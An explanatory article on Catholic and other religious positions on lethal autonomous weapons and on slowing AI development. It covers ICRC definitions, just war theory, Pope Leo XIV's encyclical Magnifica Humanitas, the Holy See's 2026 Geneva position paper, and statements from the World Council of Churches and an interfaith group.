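# Religious and moral positions on autonomous weapons and on slowing AI development

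## Autonomous weapons, slowing AI and how religious bodies take positions

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Several religious bodies, above all the Catholic Church, hold that people must never leave the decision to kill to a machine, and some of them also want the world to develop or adopt artificial intelligence (AI) more slowly. Some military officers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree because they think that autonomous weapons could make war less cruel, or that slowing AI would do more harm than good.

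Supporters and opponents often misunderstand each other because the key terms are so broad. "Autonomous" can describe a buried mine or a robot like those in films, and "slowing AI" can mean a school waiting a year to buy software or a worldwide halt to the most advanced research.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Many states share the definition of an autonomous weapon given by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes how such a weapon works. After a person activates it, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement, sound or radio signals, and its software compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. If they match, the weapon strikes.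 The adviser Neil Davison explains in the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or where and when.

Suppose an army uses a remotely piloted drone to destroy an enemy radar. A distant pilot sees the radar through the drone's camera, chooses to strike it at that moment, and fires a missile. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a backgrounder from the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), distinguishes such drones, which human operators control from a distance, from autonomous weapons, which search by themselves for whatever fits their target profile.

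Some software only recommends targets. For example, it searches satellite pictures and intercepted signals and puts a radar at the top of a list, and an officer checks the entry and orders a strike. The ICRC lists such "decision-support systems" separately from autonomous weapons, though it counts both among the military uses of AI that pose significant risks. The difference between the two becomes small if the officer approves every entry without looking.

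An autonomous weapon can be a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area. An army loads the drone with the profile of a type of radar and launches it. When the drone later detects a matching signal, it dives at the source. People chose the area, the period and the type of target, but no one chose the specific radar it attacked.

The definition depends on who picks the targets, not on how advanced the machine is. It covers mines, which the ICRC calls "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, and the rapid-fire guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. It excludes a drone that uses the latest AI to steer itself through a city if a person still picks each target. So anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapons has to say what should happen to ship defences that navies have used for years. The ICRC asks states to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the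 rest. According to its lawyers, armed forces now generally aim these weapons at objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can step in. Mines are the exception, and their effects on civilians led states to write special treaties. The lawyers also see armed forces moving towards swarms, more offensive weapons and a wider range of targets.

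States have not agreed on one wording. They negotiate in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the Weapons Convention), whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that the chair of those talks had put the word "identify" back into the draft definition beside "select and engage". Some participants objected that this could narrow the definition, presumably because a weapon that strikes without identifying anything might then escape the rules. States also differ over human control, the requirement that people understand, limit and can stop a weapon's use of force. A few participants found the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the January 2026 draft too weak.

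Some proponents of autonomous weapons speak of the machine's "decision". The ICRC's lawyers object that a human always takes the decision to launch the attack and answers for it. That is right as a matter of law, but the moral question remains, because the machine still selects the particular radar or soldier after the human has made that decision. Delegation here means letting a machine make the final decision to use lethal force against a particular target.

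### Distinction, proportionality and just war

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how armies may fight. Its rule of distinction allows them to attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. A person's protection from attack can change within seconds. Civilians lose it while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless. A civilian truck that an army borrows to carry troops to the front also becomes a lawful target for as long as it serves that purpose.

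The rule of proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Commanders may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. If an enemy radar stands beside a block of flats, they must weigh the likely deaths in the flats against how much destroying the radar would help their operation. The law has no formula for comparing the two, and commanders must make the judgement before the attack, based on what they can reasonably foresee.

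An autonomous weapon changes when people make that judgement. In the ICRC's reading, the people who activate the weapon must satisfy themselves when they activate it that every strike it might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole time it stays active. This is manageable for a ship's gun that fires only at missiles over open sea, but the ICRC thinks it hardly possible for a weapon that targets people in a city.

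No treaty regulates autonomous weapons as a class, so the Martens clause is relevant to them. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat at the Hague peace conference of 1899, and also appears in later treaties. It provides that where no specific law applies, people remain under the protection of the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* describes a meeting on whether those principles could allow a weapon to hold powers of life and death. The clause gives moral objections some legal basis, and campaigners can cite religious bodies' statements as evidence of the public conscience. Lawyers disagree about how much the clause forbids by itself.

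Just war theory, a moral tradition with a long Christian history, is older than any of these treaties. It addresses when a country may go to war and how it may fight. The Catechism, the Catholic Church's official summary of its teaching, sets four conditions for going to war, all of which must be met, as quoted in Aleteia's *What does the Catechism say about the concept of a just war* (2026). The aggressor's damage must be lasting, grave and certain. Every other way of stopping it must have failed or be unworkable. The defenders must have a real chance of succeeding. Their use of force must not cause worse evils than the one they want to end. The Catechism also limits how a country may fight, condemning as a crime any act of war that indiscriminately destroys whole cities or vast areas with their inhabitants.

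"Proportionality" thus applies to a whole war in the Catechism's fourth condition and to a single attack in the legal rule. Moral objections to autonomous weapons divide in a similar way. One objection is that they make war too easy to start. This concerns the decision to go to war, and would stand even if the weapons never hit a civilian. Another is that a machine cannot judge whom to kill, which concerns conduct in any war, including one of pure self-defence.

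### Four things that people might slow

Slowing AI can mean deliberately slowing one or more of four processes. The first is adoption, in which hospitals, schools, courts, firms and armies start using existing systems. The second is public release, in which companies let customers use the models they have trained. The third is the improvement of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, whether or not anyone outside the laboratory sees it. The fourth is the building of superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

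Different ways of slowing AI depend on different people. A bishop can keep AI tutors out of his diocese's schools without asking anyone else. A company can delay a release, which gives testers more time, though its own staff may keep using the model in the meantime. Slowing the growth of capability means limiting the training of new models, and a company that does this alone risks being overtaken by a rival. A halt to superintelligence would in principle not restrict weaker systems, but someone would have to decide which research leads to superintelligence and check that nobody is doing it.

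A hospital director might refuse to let software decide which emergency patients doctors see first until trials have run for two years. She might also hope that laboratories improve their models as fast as they can, because she expects better models to find new drugs. She can consistently want slower adoption and faster growth in capability. A critic who tells her that slowing AI would delay cures is arguing against a demand she never made. Opposing superintelligence altogether would be a further position, and she would need separate reasons for it.

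A moratorium on autonomous weapons, an agreed temporary halt to developing or using them, is a narrow way of slowing AI because it restrains only the armed forces, and only in one use. A person can support it without having a view on frontier AI, and someone who fears superintelligence may still want the navy to keep its automatic missile defences.

### How much authority a Catholic text carries

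The pope can teach in the name of the Catholic Church, which calls this teaching authority the magisterium and ranks what he and his offices publish. *Donum Veritatis* (Vatican, 1990), an instruction on the work of theologians, distinguishes the responses that Catholics owe to different kinds of teaching. They owe faith to doctrine that the Church infallibly declares to be part of God's revelation, and firm acceptance to doctrine that it proposes "in a definitive way". Teaching that it does not mean as definitive calls for a "religious submission of will and intellect", which is a loyal acceptance short of faith. The USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* calls the response owed to a pope's ordinary teaching "religious assent". By their form, the papal texts on AI are ordinary, non-definitive teaching.

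Encyclicals are pastoral letters from the pope, written chiefly to bishops but also to Catholics at large and to everyone else, according to Catholic World Report's *EWTN News explains* (2026). The Catholic broadcaster EWTN ranks them third among seven categories of papal document, with speeches, homilies and messages at the bottom. However, *A Very Short Guide to Understanding the Scope, Purpose, and Doctrinal Weight*, published in the University of Notre Dame's Church Life Journal, warns that many documents fit more than one category. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is dated 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on social justice. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) announced its publication on 25 May.

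A doctrinal note comes from a Vatican office, and its weight depends on whether the pope expressly approved it. *Donum Veritatis* states that texts from the Church's doctrinal office share in the pope's ordinary teaching authority if he has done so. *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's note on AI and human intelligence, meets that condition because Pope Francis approved it and ordered its publication. Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, issued it on 28 January 2025. A papal speech comes from the pope himself but usually carries less weight, because popes give so many, on all sorts of occasions.

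The Holy See, the central government of the Church, has its own diplomats. Like governments, it submits statements and working papers at United Nations talks. These diplomatic papers show what the Holy See wants states to agree on. Neither EWTN nor Church Life Journal gives them a rank. A Catholic who disagrees with one is disagreeing with Vatican policy, and with Church teaching only where the paper repeats it.

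A single encyclical can also contain several kinds of statement, so its rank only partly determines how much weight each one carries. The theologian Richard Gaillardetz argued that readers must separate binding doctrine in a papal document from the nonbinding theological reflection around it. In 1990 the Vatican conceded that when the Church intervenes in a question that mixes solid principles with "contingent and conjectural elements", its documents may have deficiencies, though it denied that the Church is habitually mistaken in such judgements. A Catholic officer can much more easily doubt the forecast that autonomous weapons will make wars more frequent than the moral principle that people must not leave killing to a machine.

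*Donum Veritatis* also says that a text's weight can be judged by the kind of document, how insistently the Church repeats the teaching, and how it expresses it. The teaching on weapons is strong by all three measures. Francis told G7 leaders in a speech in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. *Antiqua et nova*, a doctrinal note, repeated the sentence seven months later, and Leo put the prohibition into an encyclical in 2026. An idea that appears only once, in a speech, has a weaker claim on Catholics, even if it is widely reported.

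Most other traditions have no office that could do the same. Sunni Muslims look to many scholars and councils, whose legal opinions bind only those who accept them, and Shia Muslims follow different senior clerics. Rabbis answer questions of Jewish law for their own communities. Protestant churches vote on resolutions in separate assemblies, the Orthodox churches govern themselves, and Buddhists and Hindus have no worldwide governing body. Members of these traditions therefore often speak through joint declarations. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) mentions one from 2023, in which Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups called for urgent action against "killer robots". Such a declaration is good evidence of what its signatories believe but much weaker evidence of what Buddhism or Islam teaches, since a scholar of either tradition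 may disagree with it and still belong to that tradition.

All these bodies, and the people who argue with them, address whether a machine may decide to kill, whether people should slow AI development, or both.

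## The Catholic argument against letting machines decide to kill

The Holy See has opposed autonomous weapons in Geneva for as long as states have discussed them there. Its main argument, that killing requires moral judgement and machines have none, has hardly changed since 2014. Since then, the argument has moved from diplomats' speeches into a papal encyclical, and the Holy See's demands have become more specific.

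### From the Geneva talks to Pope Leo XIV

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative to the United Nations in Geneva, raised the subject of autonomous weapons with the members of the Weapons Convention on 14 November 2013, in a speech that the American bishops later put online as *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (2017). At the first expert meeting that states held on the weapons, the following May, he warned of an increasing "dehumanization of warfare", according to Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014). He argued that a machine might obey humanitarian law and still be unfit to decide over life and death, because that decision requires human qualities, such as compassion, that nobody can program. Tomasi granted that soldiers often fail to show compassion in the heat of battle, but they are capable of it.

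The Holy See took longer to settle what states should do about these weapons. In April 2015, according to Vatican Radio (2015), Tomasi thought it wise to prohibit lethal robotic weapons that humans cannot effectively control. That left room for weapons that humans can effectively control. In November 2018 his successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, asked states to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons before an arms race began and inequality and instability grew, according to Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018). Two members of the Holy See's Geneva mission, Abi Ghanem and Saldi (2021), later collected the early statements in a book. In their editorial, they observe that fascination with new weapons has often outpaced people's thinking about responsibility, conscience and law.

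By December 2021 the mission was openly disappointed that the experts had made so little progress towards negotiating a treaty, according to *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021). In September 2023 the Holy See's foreign minister, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, added an interim demand, asking the UN General Assembly to pause the weapons for long enough to negotiate an agreement, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023).

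Pope Francis gave the best-known version of the argument on 14 June 2024, when he told the leaders of the G7 industrial democracies that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He asked them to reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons and to ban their use, starting with a commitment to more human control. His reasoning depends on a distinction between choosing and deciding, which the priest Коцур (2024) explains in *Святий Престол*. A machine makes a technical choice by using an algorithm to compare options and pick one. People can also decide in their hearts, and an ethical decision considers the results, the values at stake and the duties that follow from those values.

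Suppose that software ranks two routes for a convoy by speed and risk. An officer may see that the faster route would draw enemy fire onto a village, and that she owes the villagers something whatever the ranking. A programmer could add a penalty for villages, but that would express the programmer's judgement about villages in general, and the machine would still owe nobody anything. Francis therefore objected to letting a machine's choice replace a human decision when someone's life depends on it, though he did not deny that machines choose.

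Archbishop Ettore Balestrero raised the speech at the Geneva talks that August. He asked for "a solid legally binding instrument" and, until states agree on one, an immediate moratorium on developing and using the weapons, according to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* (2024). He called it "profoundly distressing" that armies were using battlefields to test new weapons. The Holy See also backed the UN Secretary-General's proposal for a treaty by 2026. The treaty would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons "that operate without human control or supervision", according to a statement from the Holy See Mission in New York.

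In January 2025 the argument entered a doctrinal note, *Antiqua et nova*. The note calls weapons that identify and strike targets without direct human intervention a cause for grave ethical concern, because they lack the human capacity for moral judgement, and it repeats Francis's call for a ban on their use. It also warns that if autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, states may stop treating it as a last resort. It adds that machines that kill precisely are a small step from machines that destroy on a large scale, which is why some AI researchers fear for the survival of whole regions or even of humanity.

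Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, has kept to this position. Gallagher repeated the call for a moratorium at a UN Security Council debate that year, according to Independent Catholic News' *Holy See urges moratorium on autonomous weapons at UN debate on AI*. In December 2025, Leo warned that political and military leaders increasingly "shirk responsibility" by leaving decisions about life and death to machines, Payne reports in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports that Monsignor Daniel Pacho asked states in February 2026 to adopt the moratorium immediately, because autonomous weapons make responsibility disappear and lower the threshold for war. He was speaking at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for arms control. The same claims appeared in an encyclical three months later.

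### What *Magnifica Humanitas* argues

Leo begins his discussion of autonomous weapons with the causes of war. He describes conflicts whose backers no longer seek a definitive victory, because continued fighting brings them power and income. According to the American bishops' (USCCB) guide to the encyclical, he also blames the new arms race on economic and political interests and on a "relational poverty" that leads people to use force. He therefore treats AI as a better instrument for people who already profit from war, not as the origin of the problem.

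Paragraph 197, excerpted by CCJR (2026), a council of centres for Christian-Jewish relations, is about starting wars. Leo writes that autonomous weapons are becoming easier to deploy, which makes war more "feasible" and less subject to human control. He thinks this violates the principle that states may use armed force only as a last resort in legitimate self-defence. That goes too far if taken literally, because a government with convenient weapons can still try every alternative first. It is more plausible that governments will try fewer alternatives when they would lose fewer soldiers in a war. Leo concludes that "the most rigorous ethical constraints" must apply to the development and use of AI in warfare, to protect human dignity and the sanctity of life and to avoid an arms race.

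That paragraph does not yet rule out letting a machine kill. A government could answer it by promising to use autonomous weapons only in wars it would have had to fight anyway.

Leo writes in paragraph 198, "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable." He argues that moral judgement is not calculation, so people may not entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to machines. The word "irreversible" extends the rule beyond weapons that shoot. An automated cyberattack that permanently wrecked a city's water supply would fall under it even if the attack killed nobody directly. Irreversibility also helps explain why killing differs from most tasks people hand over to software. If a bank's program wrongly refuses a loan, an employee can grant it the next day, but nobody can undo a wrongful death, so the human judgement has to come before the act.

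Leo concedes in the same paragraph that it matters which values developers instil in AI systems. This is consistent with his argument against letting machines decide to kill. A program that recommends targets is less dangerous if its developers have trained it to recognise hospitals and to report its own uncertainty. For Leo, that training improves the program's calculations but does not turn them into moral judgements, so even a very well-trained system may only advise.

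He then gives three criteria for using AI in war. The first is that responsibility must be "clearly defined at every stage", as Human Rights Watch quotes him, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for concrete decisions. An army that buys targeting software would have to establish beforehand who is responsible for faulty training data and who for an officer's careless approval. The other two are that people must have time to judge and that civilians must be protected.

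From the criteria Leo moves to three requirements:

- Decisions must be traceable, so that an investigator can later reconstruct who approved a strike and on what information.
- Human beings must keep control of lethal force, and their control must be "effective, self-aware and responsible".
- States must agree on an international framework.

The requirement of control applies to more than autonomous weapons. Leo says that people cannot delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", so an army cannot meet his standard simply by having a person approve each strike. For example, an officer might order a strike on a house because a decision-support program ranked it first, even though she cannot find out why. An opaque process would then have picked the target, and she would have done little more than approve it.

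However, Leo does not ask armies to give up AI. In paragraph 183 he acknowledges that AI can help to defend civilians. He also warns there, and repeated at his general audience on 25 November 2026, that states can quickly turn a defensive tool to attack, until "the fine line between protection and aggression becomes blurred". At the audience he also affirmed that governments have a right to legitimate defence, according to Angelus News' *In the face of war, there is no room for resignation*. Software that tracks incoming drones so that a gun can shoot them down might track people on a road if given a different target profile. Leo's acceptance of defensive AI therefore does not cover every weapon that a government calls defensive.

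### The position paper of November 2026

Six months after publication, the Holy See turned the encyclical's principles into proposals for states. It submitted them in a position paper dated 19 November to the Seventh Review Conference of the Weapons Convention, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. According to Vatican News, the Holy See's diplomats took the final report that the governmental experts had adopted on 3 September as proof of broad agreement. They argued that it was time to turn shared knowledge into a working framework.

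Many governments maintain that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, provided that autonomous weapons obey it. The Holy See disagrees. It argues that rules about whom a weapon may hit do not settle whether anyone may delegate the decision to use lethal force to a machine. It also appeals to the Martens clause, since conduct that breaks no explicit rule may still offend the public conscience.

The Holy See's remaining reason is that applying the law takes human judgment. Someone must interpret the rule of proportionality and the ban on unnecessary suffering, which forbids armies to hurt even enemy soldiers more than their military purpose requires. That interpretation requires good faith and prudence, which the Holy See calls unique and irreplaceable human virtues. Technical progress could weaken this reason more than the others. If engineers built a system whose proportionality assessments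 independent lawyers consistently preferred to those of officers, the claim that machines cannot apply the law would become harder to defend. The Holy See could still reply that a system can produce good assessments without acting in good faith. The prior question would also remain, because it does not depend on how well the machine performs.

The Holy See also argues that AI has made war as a whole "faster and more impersonal", partly by "reducing victims to data", as Payne quotes the paper. Those who decide lose touch with the people harmed. This also affects peacekeeping and rebuilding, which depend in part on how the two sides fought. The Holy See also fears that machine learning, programming errors, biased data or cyberattacks could make weapons behave unpredictably. The algorithms of opposing forces might interact in ways that neither side foresaw and set off a rapid escalation. For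 example, if two navies each programmed their drones to return fire immediately, a single false reading could start a battle before any officer on either side knew of it.

The paper's most demanding requirements concern human control. People who authorise a weapon must take into account the context, the system's limits and the foreseeable consequences. Screens and procedures must give them a real opportunity to question a recommendation and to refuse it. The Holy See holds that when operations move too fast for that, supervision is only nominal and does not count as control. For example, an operator who receives 120 recommendations an hour would have 30 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she is not in control by the Holy See's standard, even though she is a human "in the loop" with the authority to refuse. The army would have to slow the operation down or do without the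 system.

The Holy See also says that the means of control must keep working when communications deteriorate. Armies want weapons that can finish an attack alone largely because enemy jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The Holy See does not accept a broken link as a reason to let a weapon continue without control, but Vatican News does not report its view on how armies should then keep control. A weapon could be designed to abandon its attack whenever it loses contact, but it would then lose much of its military value.

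No one may shift responsibility to "the machine" either. Those who design, train, authorise and use these systems must answer for them, and the Holy See wants documented roles, system records and operating logs to make that possible. In late October, Leo had urged the states about to meet in Geneva to take concrete measures to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. He had also criticised proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personality, as reported in El Diario de Sonora's *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas letales* (2026). He feared that such proposals would hide the humans responsible and leave injured people to confront a faceless entity.

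The Holy See's demands differ in timing and in scope:

| Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Suspend now, while states negotiate | Development and use of lethal autonomous weapons systems |
| Prohibit | Systems that target human beings, and systems whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties |
| Regulate by treaty | The remaining autonomous weapons |
| Continue to develop | AI that protects civilians, gives early warning or helps to verify arms-control agreements |

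The wording of the suspension and the prohibition comes from a sentence quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which does not cover regulating the remaining weapons. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) summarises the proposal as prohibiting one class of weapons and regulating the other, which fits the Holy See's request for a binding agreement to regulate the weapons.

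The Holy See's prohibition is stricter than the legal rule of proportionality, which would let a commander accept some civilian deaths in the flats beside the enemy radar. Under the Holy See's wording, if the army could expect even one accidental death in the flats, it could not send an autonomous weapon, though a piloted drone might lawfully carry out the same strike. It is less clear whether the prohibition covers the deaths of the radar's own crew. The weapon homes in on a signal and does not target the crew as human beings, but their deaths would hardly be accidental. States would have to settle this before they could apply the rule.

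The prohibition also uses different criteria from the Secretary-General's formula that the Holy See had endorsed earlier. It depends on what a weapon targets and whom it may harm, rather than on whether the weapon operates without human control or supervision. It therefore covers a sentry gun that fires on people by itself while a guard watches, ready to switch it off, which the earlier formula might allow.

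If autonomous weapons are defined broadly, the moratorium would also require navies to switch off ships' automatic defensive guns until the talks ended. The Holy See probably does not want this, since over open sea these guns neither target people nor endanger bystanders and would belong in the regulated class. But the sentence on the moratorium makes no exception for them.

The Holy See also revived its 2021 proposal for an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence. It suggested that states study setting up a body to oversee the peaceful use of AI, modelled on the institutions that monitor activities in outer space. The paper does not question the right to armed defence or address the dispute over whether Leo regards just war theory as outdated.

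### The argument in steps

Leo and his diplomats never set out their case as a numbered proof, but its main line runs as follows.

1. Every human being, including an enemy soldier, has a dignity that no circumstance can remove. *This does not need belief in God, by the Church's own account.*
2. Whoever decides to kill a human being must therefore make a moral judgement: recognise the other as a person, weigh the duties at stake and answer for the decision. *This does not need belief in God.*
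3. A machine can only calculate, and moral judgement is more than calculation. *This does not need belief in God as a claim about present machines. As a claim about every possible machine, it rests in Catholic thought partly on belief in a soul that God creates.*
4. An autonomous weapon that targets people leaves to a machine the decision to kill a particular person. *This does not need belief in God.*
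5. People must therefore not use such weapons against human beings.

The Holy See's policy follows from this conclusion and two further claims, neither of which requires belief in God. The first is that someone who has no time to understand or refuse a strike has not judged it, so nominal supervision does not help. The second is that competing states will not reliably restrain themselves individually, so they need a treaty.

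The premise about human dignity has both religious and non-religious grounds. *Dignitas infinita*, a declaration that the Holy See Press Office (2024) released, describes the principle as "fully recognizable even by reason alone". It adds that revelation confirms this dignity, because God created human beings in his image and Christ redeemed them. It also credits the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which contains no theology, with reaffirming the same dignity. The Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is more openly theological. Near the opening, Leo quotes the teaching that the mystery of humanity becomes clear only in Christ. Paragraph 50, which Albert (2026) quotes in *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, grounds dignity in the image of God.

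An atheist can thus accept that every soldier has dignity but must explain it without appealing to God. If she grounds dignity in the capacity to reason and act for reasons, as many philosophers do, she has to consider whether a sufficiently advanced machine could share that capacity and so have dignity too. A Catholic who grounds dignity in the image of God has a reason to rule out machine dignity in advance.

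The Catholic objection to autonomous weapons depends on who makes the decision to kill. Catholic teaching allows soldiers to kill in legitimate defence, so "the sanctity of life", as Leo puts it, cannot by itself justify rejecting these weapons while accepting rifles. The phrase also sounds more religious than the argument requires.

People with no religious commitment have reached the premise about moral judgement independently. The ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) argues on humanitarian grounds that when an army uses an autonomous weapon against people, no one feels the weight of the decision to kill, and the person who authorised the weapon never has to face the killing. The essay treats this as a moral line rather than a question of acceptable risk, and cites the UN Secretary-General, who has used the same expression. The Martens clause, which does not mention God,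 offers a legal route to a similar conclusion. Mauri's *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* uses the clause to examine the Vatican's diplomatic statements and doctrine.

The claim about machines depends most on religious belief. In November the Holy See argued that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising others as people. A drone comparing a heat signature with a target profile does none of this, and seeing that requires no theology. But Balestrero went much further in Geneva in 2024, claiming that no set of algorithms could replicate the human capacity for moral judgement, "no matter how complex". Catholics can base this claim on the doctrine that God directly creates each human soul, which no engineer could reproduce. A non-believer would need a theory of mind on which computation can never amount to conscience, and philosophers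 disagree about such theories.

The modest claim is enough for a treaty in the next few years, because it covers every weapon that armies now have or are likely to buy soon. The bolder claim matters for how long the ban should last. Someone who accepts only the modest claim must be willing to reopen the question if machines change a great deal, whereas the Holy See does not contemplate reopening it.

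The premise about delegation faces a secular objection. The ICRC's lawyers point out that a human always decides to launch the attack. A defender of autonomous weapons can add that this person has already made the judgment, just as a gunner does when he shells a position without seeing who is in it. Francis's distinction suggests the reply that the commander never decided whether to kill the particular man the weapon finds, who may be trying to surrender. Philosophers disagree about whether she must make that decision, and an encyclical can't settle the question for people outside the Church.

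The claims that autonomous weapons make war more feasible, erase responsibility and could escalate a conflict out of control are not among these steps. They are predictions, and believers have no better evidence for them than anyone else. If all of them were false, Leo's argument in paragraph 197 would fail and the moratorium would be less urgent. His objection to delegating the decision to kill would still hold, because none of its premises depends on how often the weapons make mistakes or how many wars they cause.

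## What other religious traditions say about autonomous weapons

Outside the Catholic Church, the most persistent religious campaigners against autonomous weapons are the World Council of Churches (WCC), a fellowship of Protestant, Orthodox and Anglican churches, and Soka Gakkai International (SGI), a Buddhist movement that began in Japan. American evangelicals have been more permissive. Judaism and Islam have detailed laws on war and responsibility, which rabbis and jurists could apply to these weapons in different ways.

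### The interfaith statement of 2023

Several faith groups in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons, formed an interfaith group at a meeting in Costa Rica. In May 2023 they addressed the Weapons Convention's expert group in Geneva (Soka Gakkai International, *Stopping Killer Robots*). Fifteen organisations endorsed their statement (World Council of Churches, *Statement of the Inter-faith Group of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, 2023).

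The signatories want a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that cannot be used with "meaningful human control". They would let armies keep weapons with limited autonomy, under rules that preserve such control. The ban would cover a sentry gun that fires on people by itself, but a drone that hunts for radars might remain legal if its operators kept enough control over it.

This was a more modest demand than some of the same groups had made before. An earlier interfaith declaration called for "a comprehensive, pre-emptive ban" on fully autonomous weapons, according to the World Council of Churches' *Religious leaders urge a ban on fully autonomous weapons*. In February 2021 the WCC, SGI and a Californian branch of the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi urged "firm rejection" of the weapons' development. Their plea, published by Soka Gakkai International (2021), covered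 policing as well as war. By 2023 the interfaith group was asking for a mix of prohibition and regulation, much as the ICRC does.

The signatories base their demands on a respect for life that they say all their traditions teach. They object to "digital dehumanisation", the reduction of people to data for a machine to process. They also believe that machines will never have human consciousness or feel empathy, and say that many AI scientists largely agree. The claim about consciousness is weak support for a ban, because scientists and philosophers disagree about whether machines could become conscious. The objection to dehumanisation is stronger, since it applies to any weapon that kills a man because his heat signature matches a target profile, whatever engineers may build later.

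Pax Christi International's *“Protect Us All” from this Threat to Humanity* (2023) describes the fifteen signatories as Christian, Buddhist and Muslim organisations, but the list is narrower than that suggests. Six are from New Zealand, and two are national branches of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. SGI is the only Buddhist body. No council of Muslim scholars signed, so "Muslim" presumably refers to the Sustainable Peace and Development Organization, a Pakistani group whose chief executive later spoke on an interfaith panel that included Islam. No Jewish or Hindu organisation signed. The statement shows that campaigners from several faiths can agree on a policy, but the WCC is the only signatory that represents a large number of churches.

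### The World Council of Churches and the pacifists

The World Council of Churches (WCC) has 356 member churches with more than 580 million Christians. The Catholic Church works with it but is not a member. The WCC's governing bodies can try to persuade member churches but cannot give them orders.

The executive committee of the World Council of Churches (WCC) first took a position on autonomous weapons in November 2019, when it called them "fundamentally objectionable and unconscionable", according to Sight Magazine's *World Council of Churches calls for an end to statelessness amid flurry*. It asked member churches to press their governments for a ban. In 2021 the WCC published a campaign guide for congregations in six languages. The United Church of Canada's *Mission & Service partner urges banning killer robots* quotes the guide's foreword, in which the Anglican bishop Christopher Cocksworth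 called the weapons a "unique menace". A newly elected executive committee repeated the demand in November 2022, asking for a ban on development as well as use.

Jerry Pillay, general secretary of the World Council of Churches (WCC), gave the fullest version of the council's argument in his *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council* (2026). He argued that letting machines make decisions that could kill or injure undermines the dignity God gives to every human being. He also said it contradicts "Just Peace", the WCC's teaching that Christians should work to prevent and end violence rather than focus on when war is justified. Like Archbishop Balestrero in Geneva, he said no machine could ever acquire the moral reasoning and empathy that such decisions need.

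Pillay was more specific than most religious leaders about human control. He said that people must be able to interrupt a weapon at any stage, that its operators must fully understand its capabilities, its limits and what it might do, and that human beings must answer for any harm. The first requirement, like the Holy See's demand for control that survives jamming, would rule out a drone that finishes its attack alone. The second could exclude many systems based on machine learning, since even their designers often cannot predict how they will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Pillay said that manufacturers, programmers, commanders, operators and governments could be responsible for harm, and he asked for laws that assign responsibility clearly, but he did not propose how to divide it among them.

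Kolade Fadahunsi, a Nigerian Methodist minister, sits on the international affairs commission of the World Council of Churches (WCC). At an interfaith panel in Geneva in August 2024, he cited the commandment against killing and asked who would "carry this sin" if a machine killed without human control, according to the WCC's *Faith communities take a stand against lethal autonomous weapons*. Most churches let soldiers kill in some circumstances, so the commandment alone cannot settle the matter. His question is harder to dismiss, because a soldier who commits a war crime can confess and repent, but if a weapon kills a child in circumstances nobody foresaw, its commander may sincerely believe that she has nothing to confess.

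In June 2026 the World Council of Churches (WCC) went beyond autonomous weapons by signing an appeal from civil society groups to technology companies and states. The appeal called for a halt to the use of AI in military "kill chains", the steps by which an army finds, selects and strikes a target. *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* (2026) lists decision-support systems, software that generates targets, remote biometric surveillance and large language models among the tools covered. Under such a halt, an officer could not use a program that merely ranked possible targets, even if she checked every one. Pope Leo's encyclical would allow such a program if she could understand its reasoning and had time to refuse.

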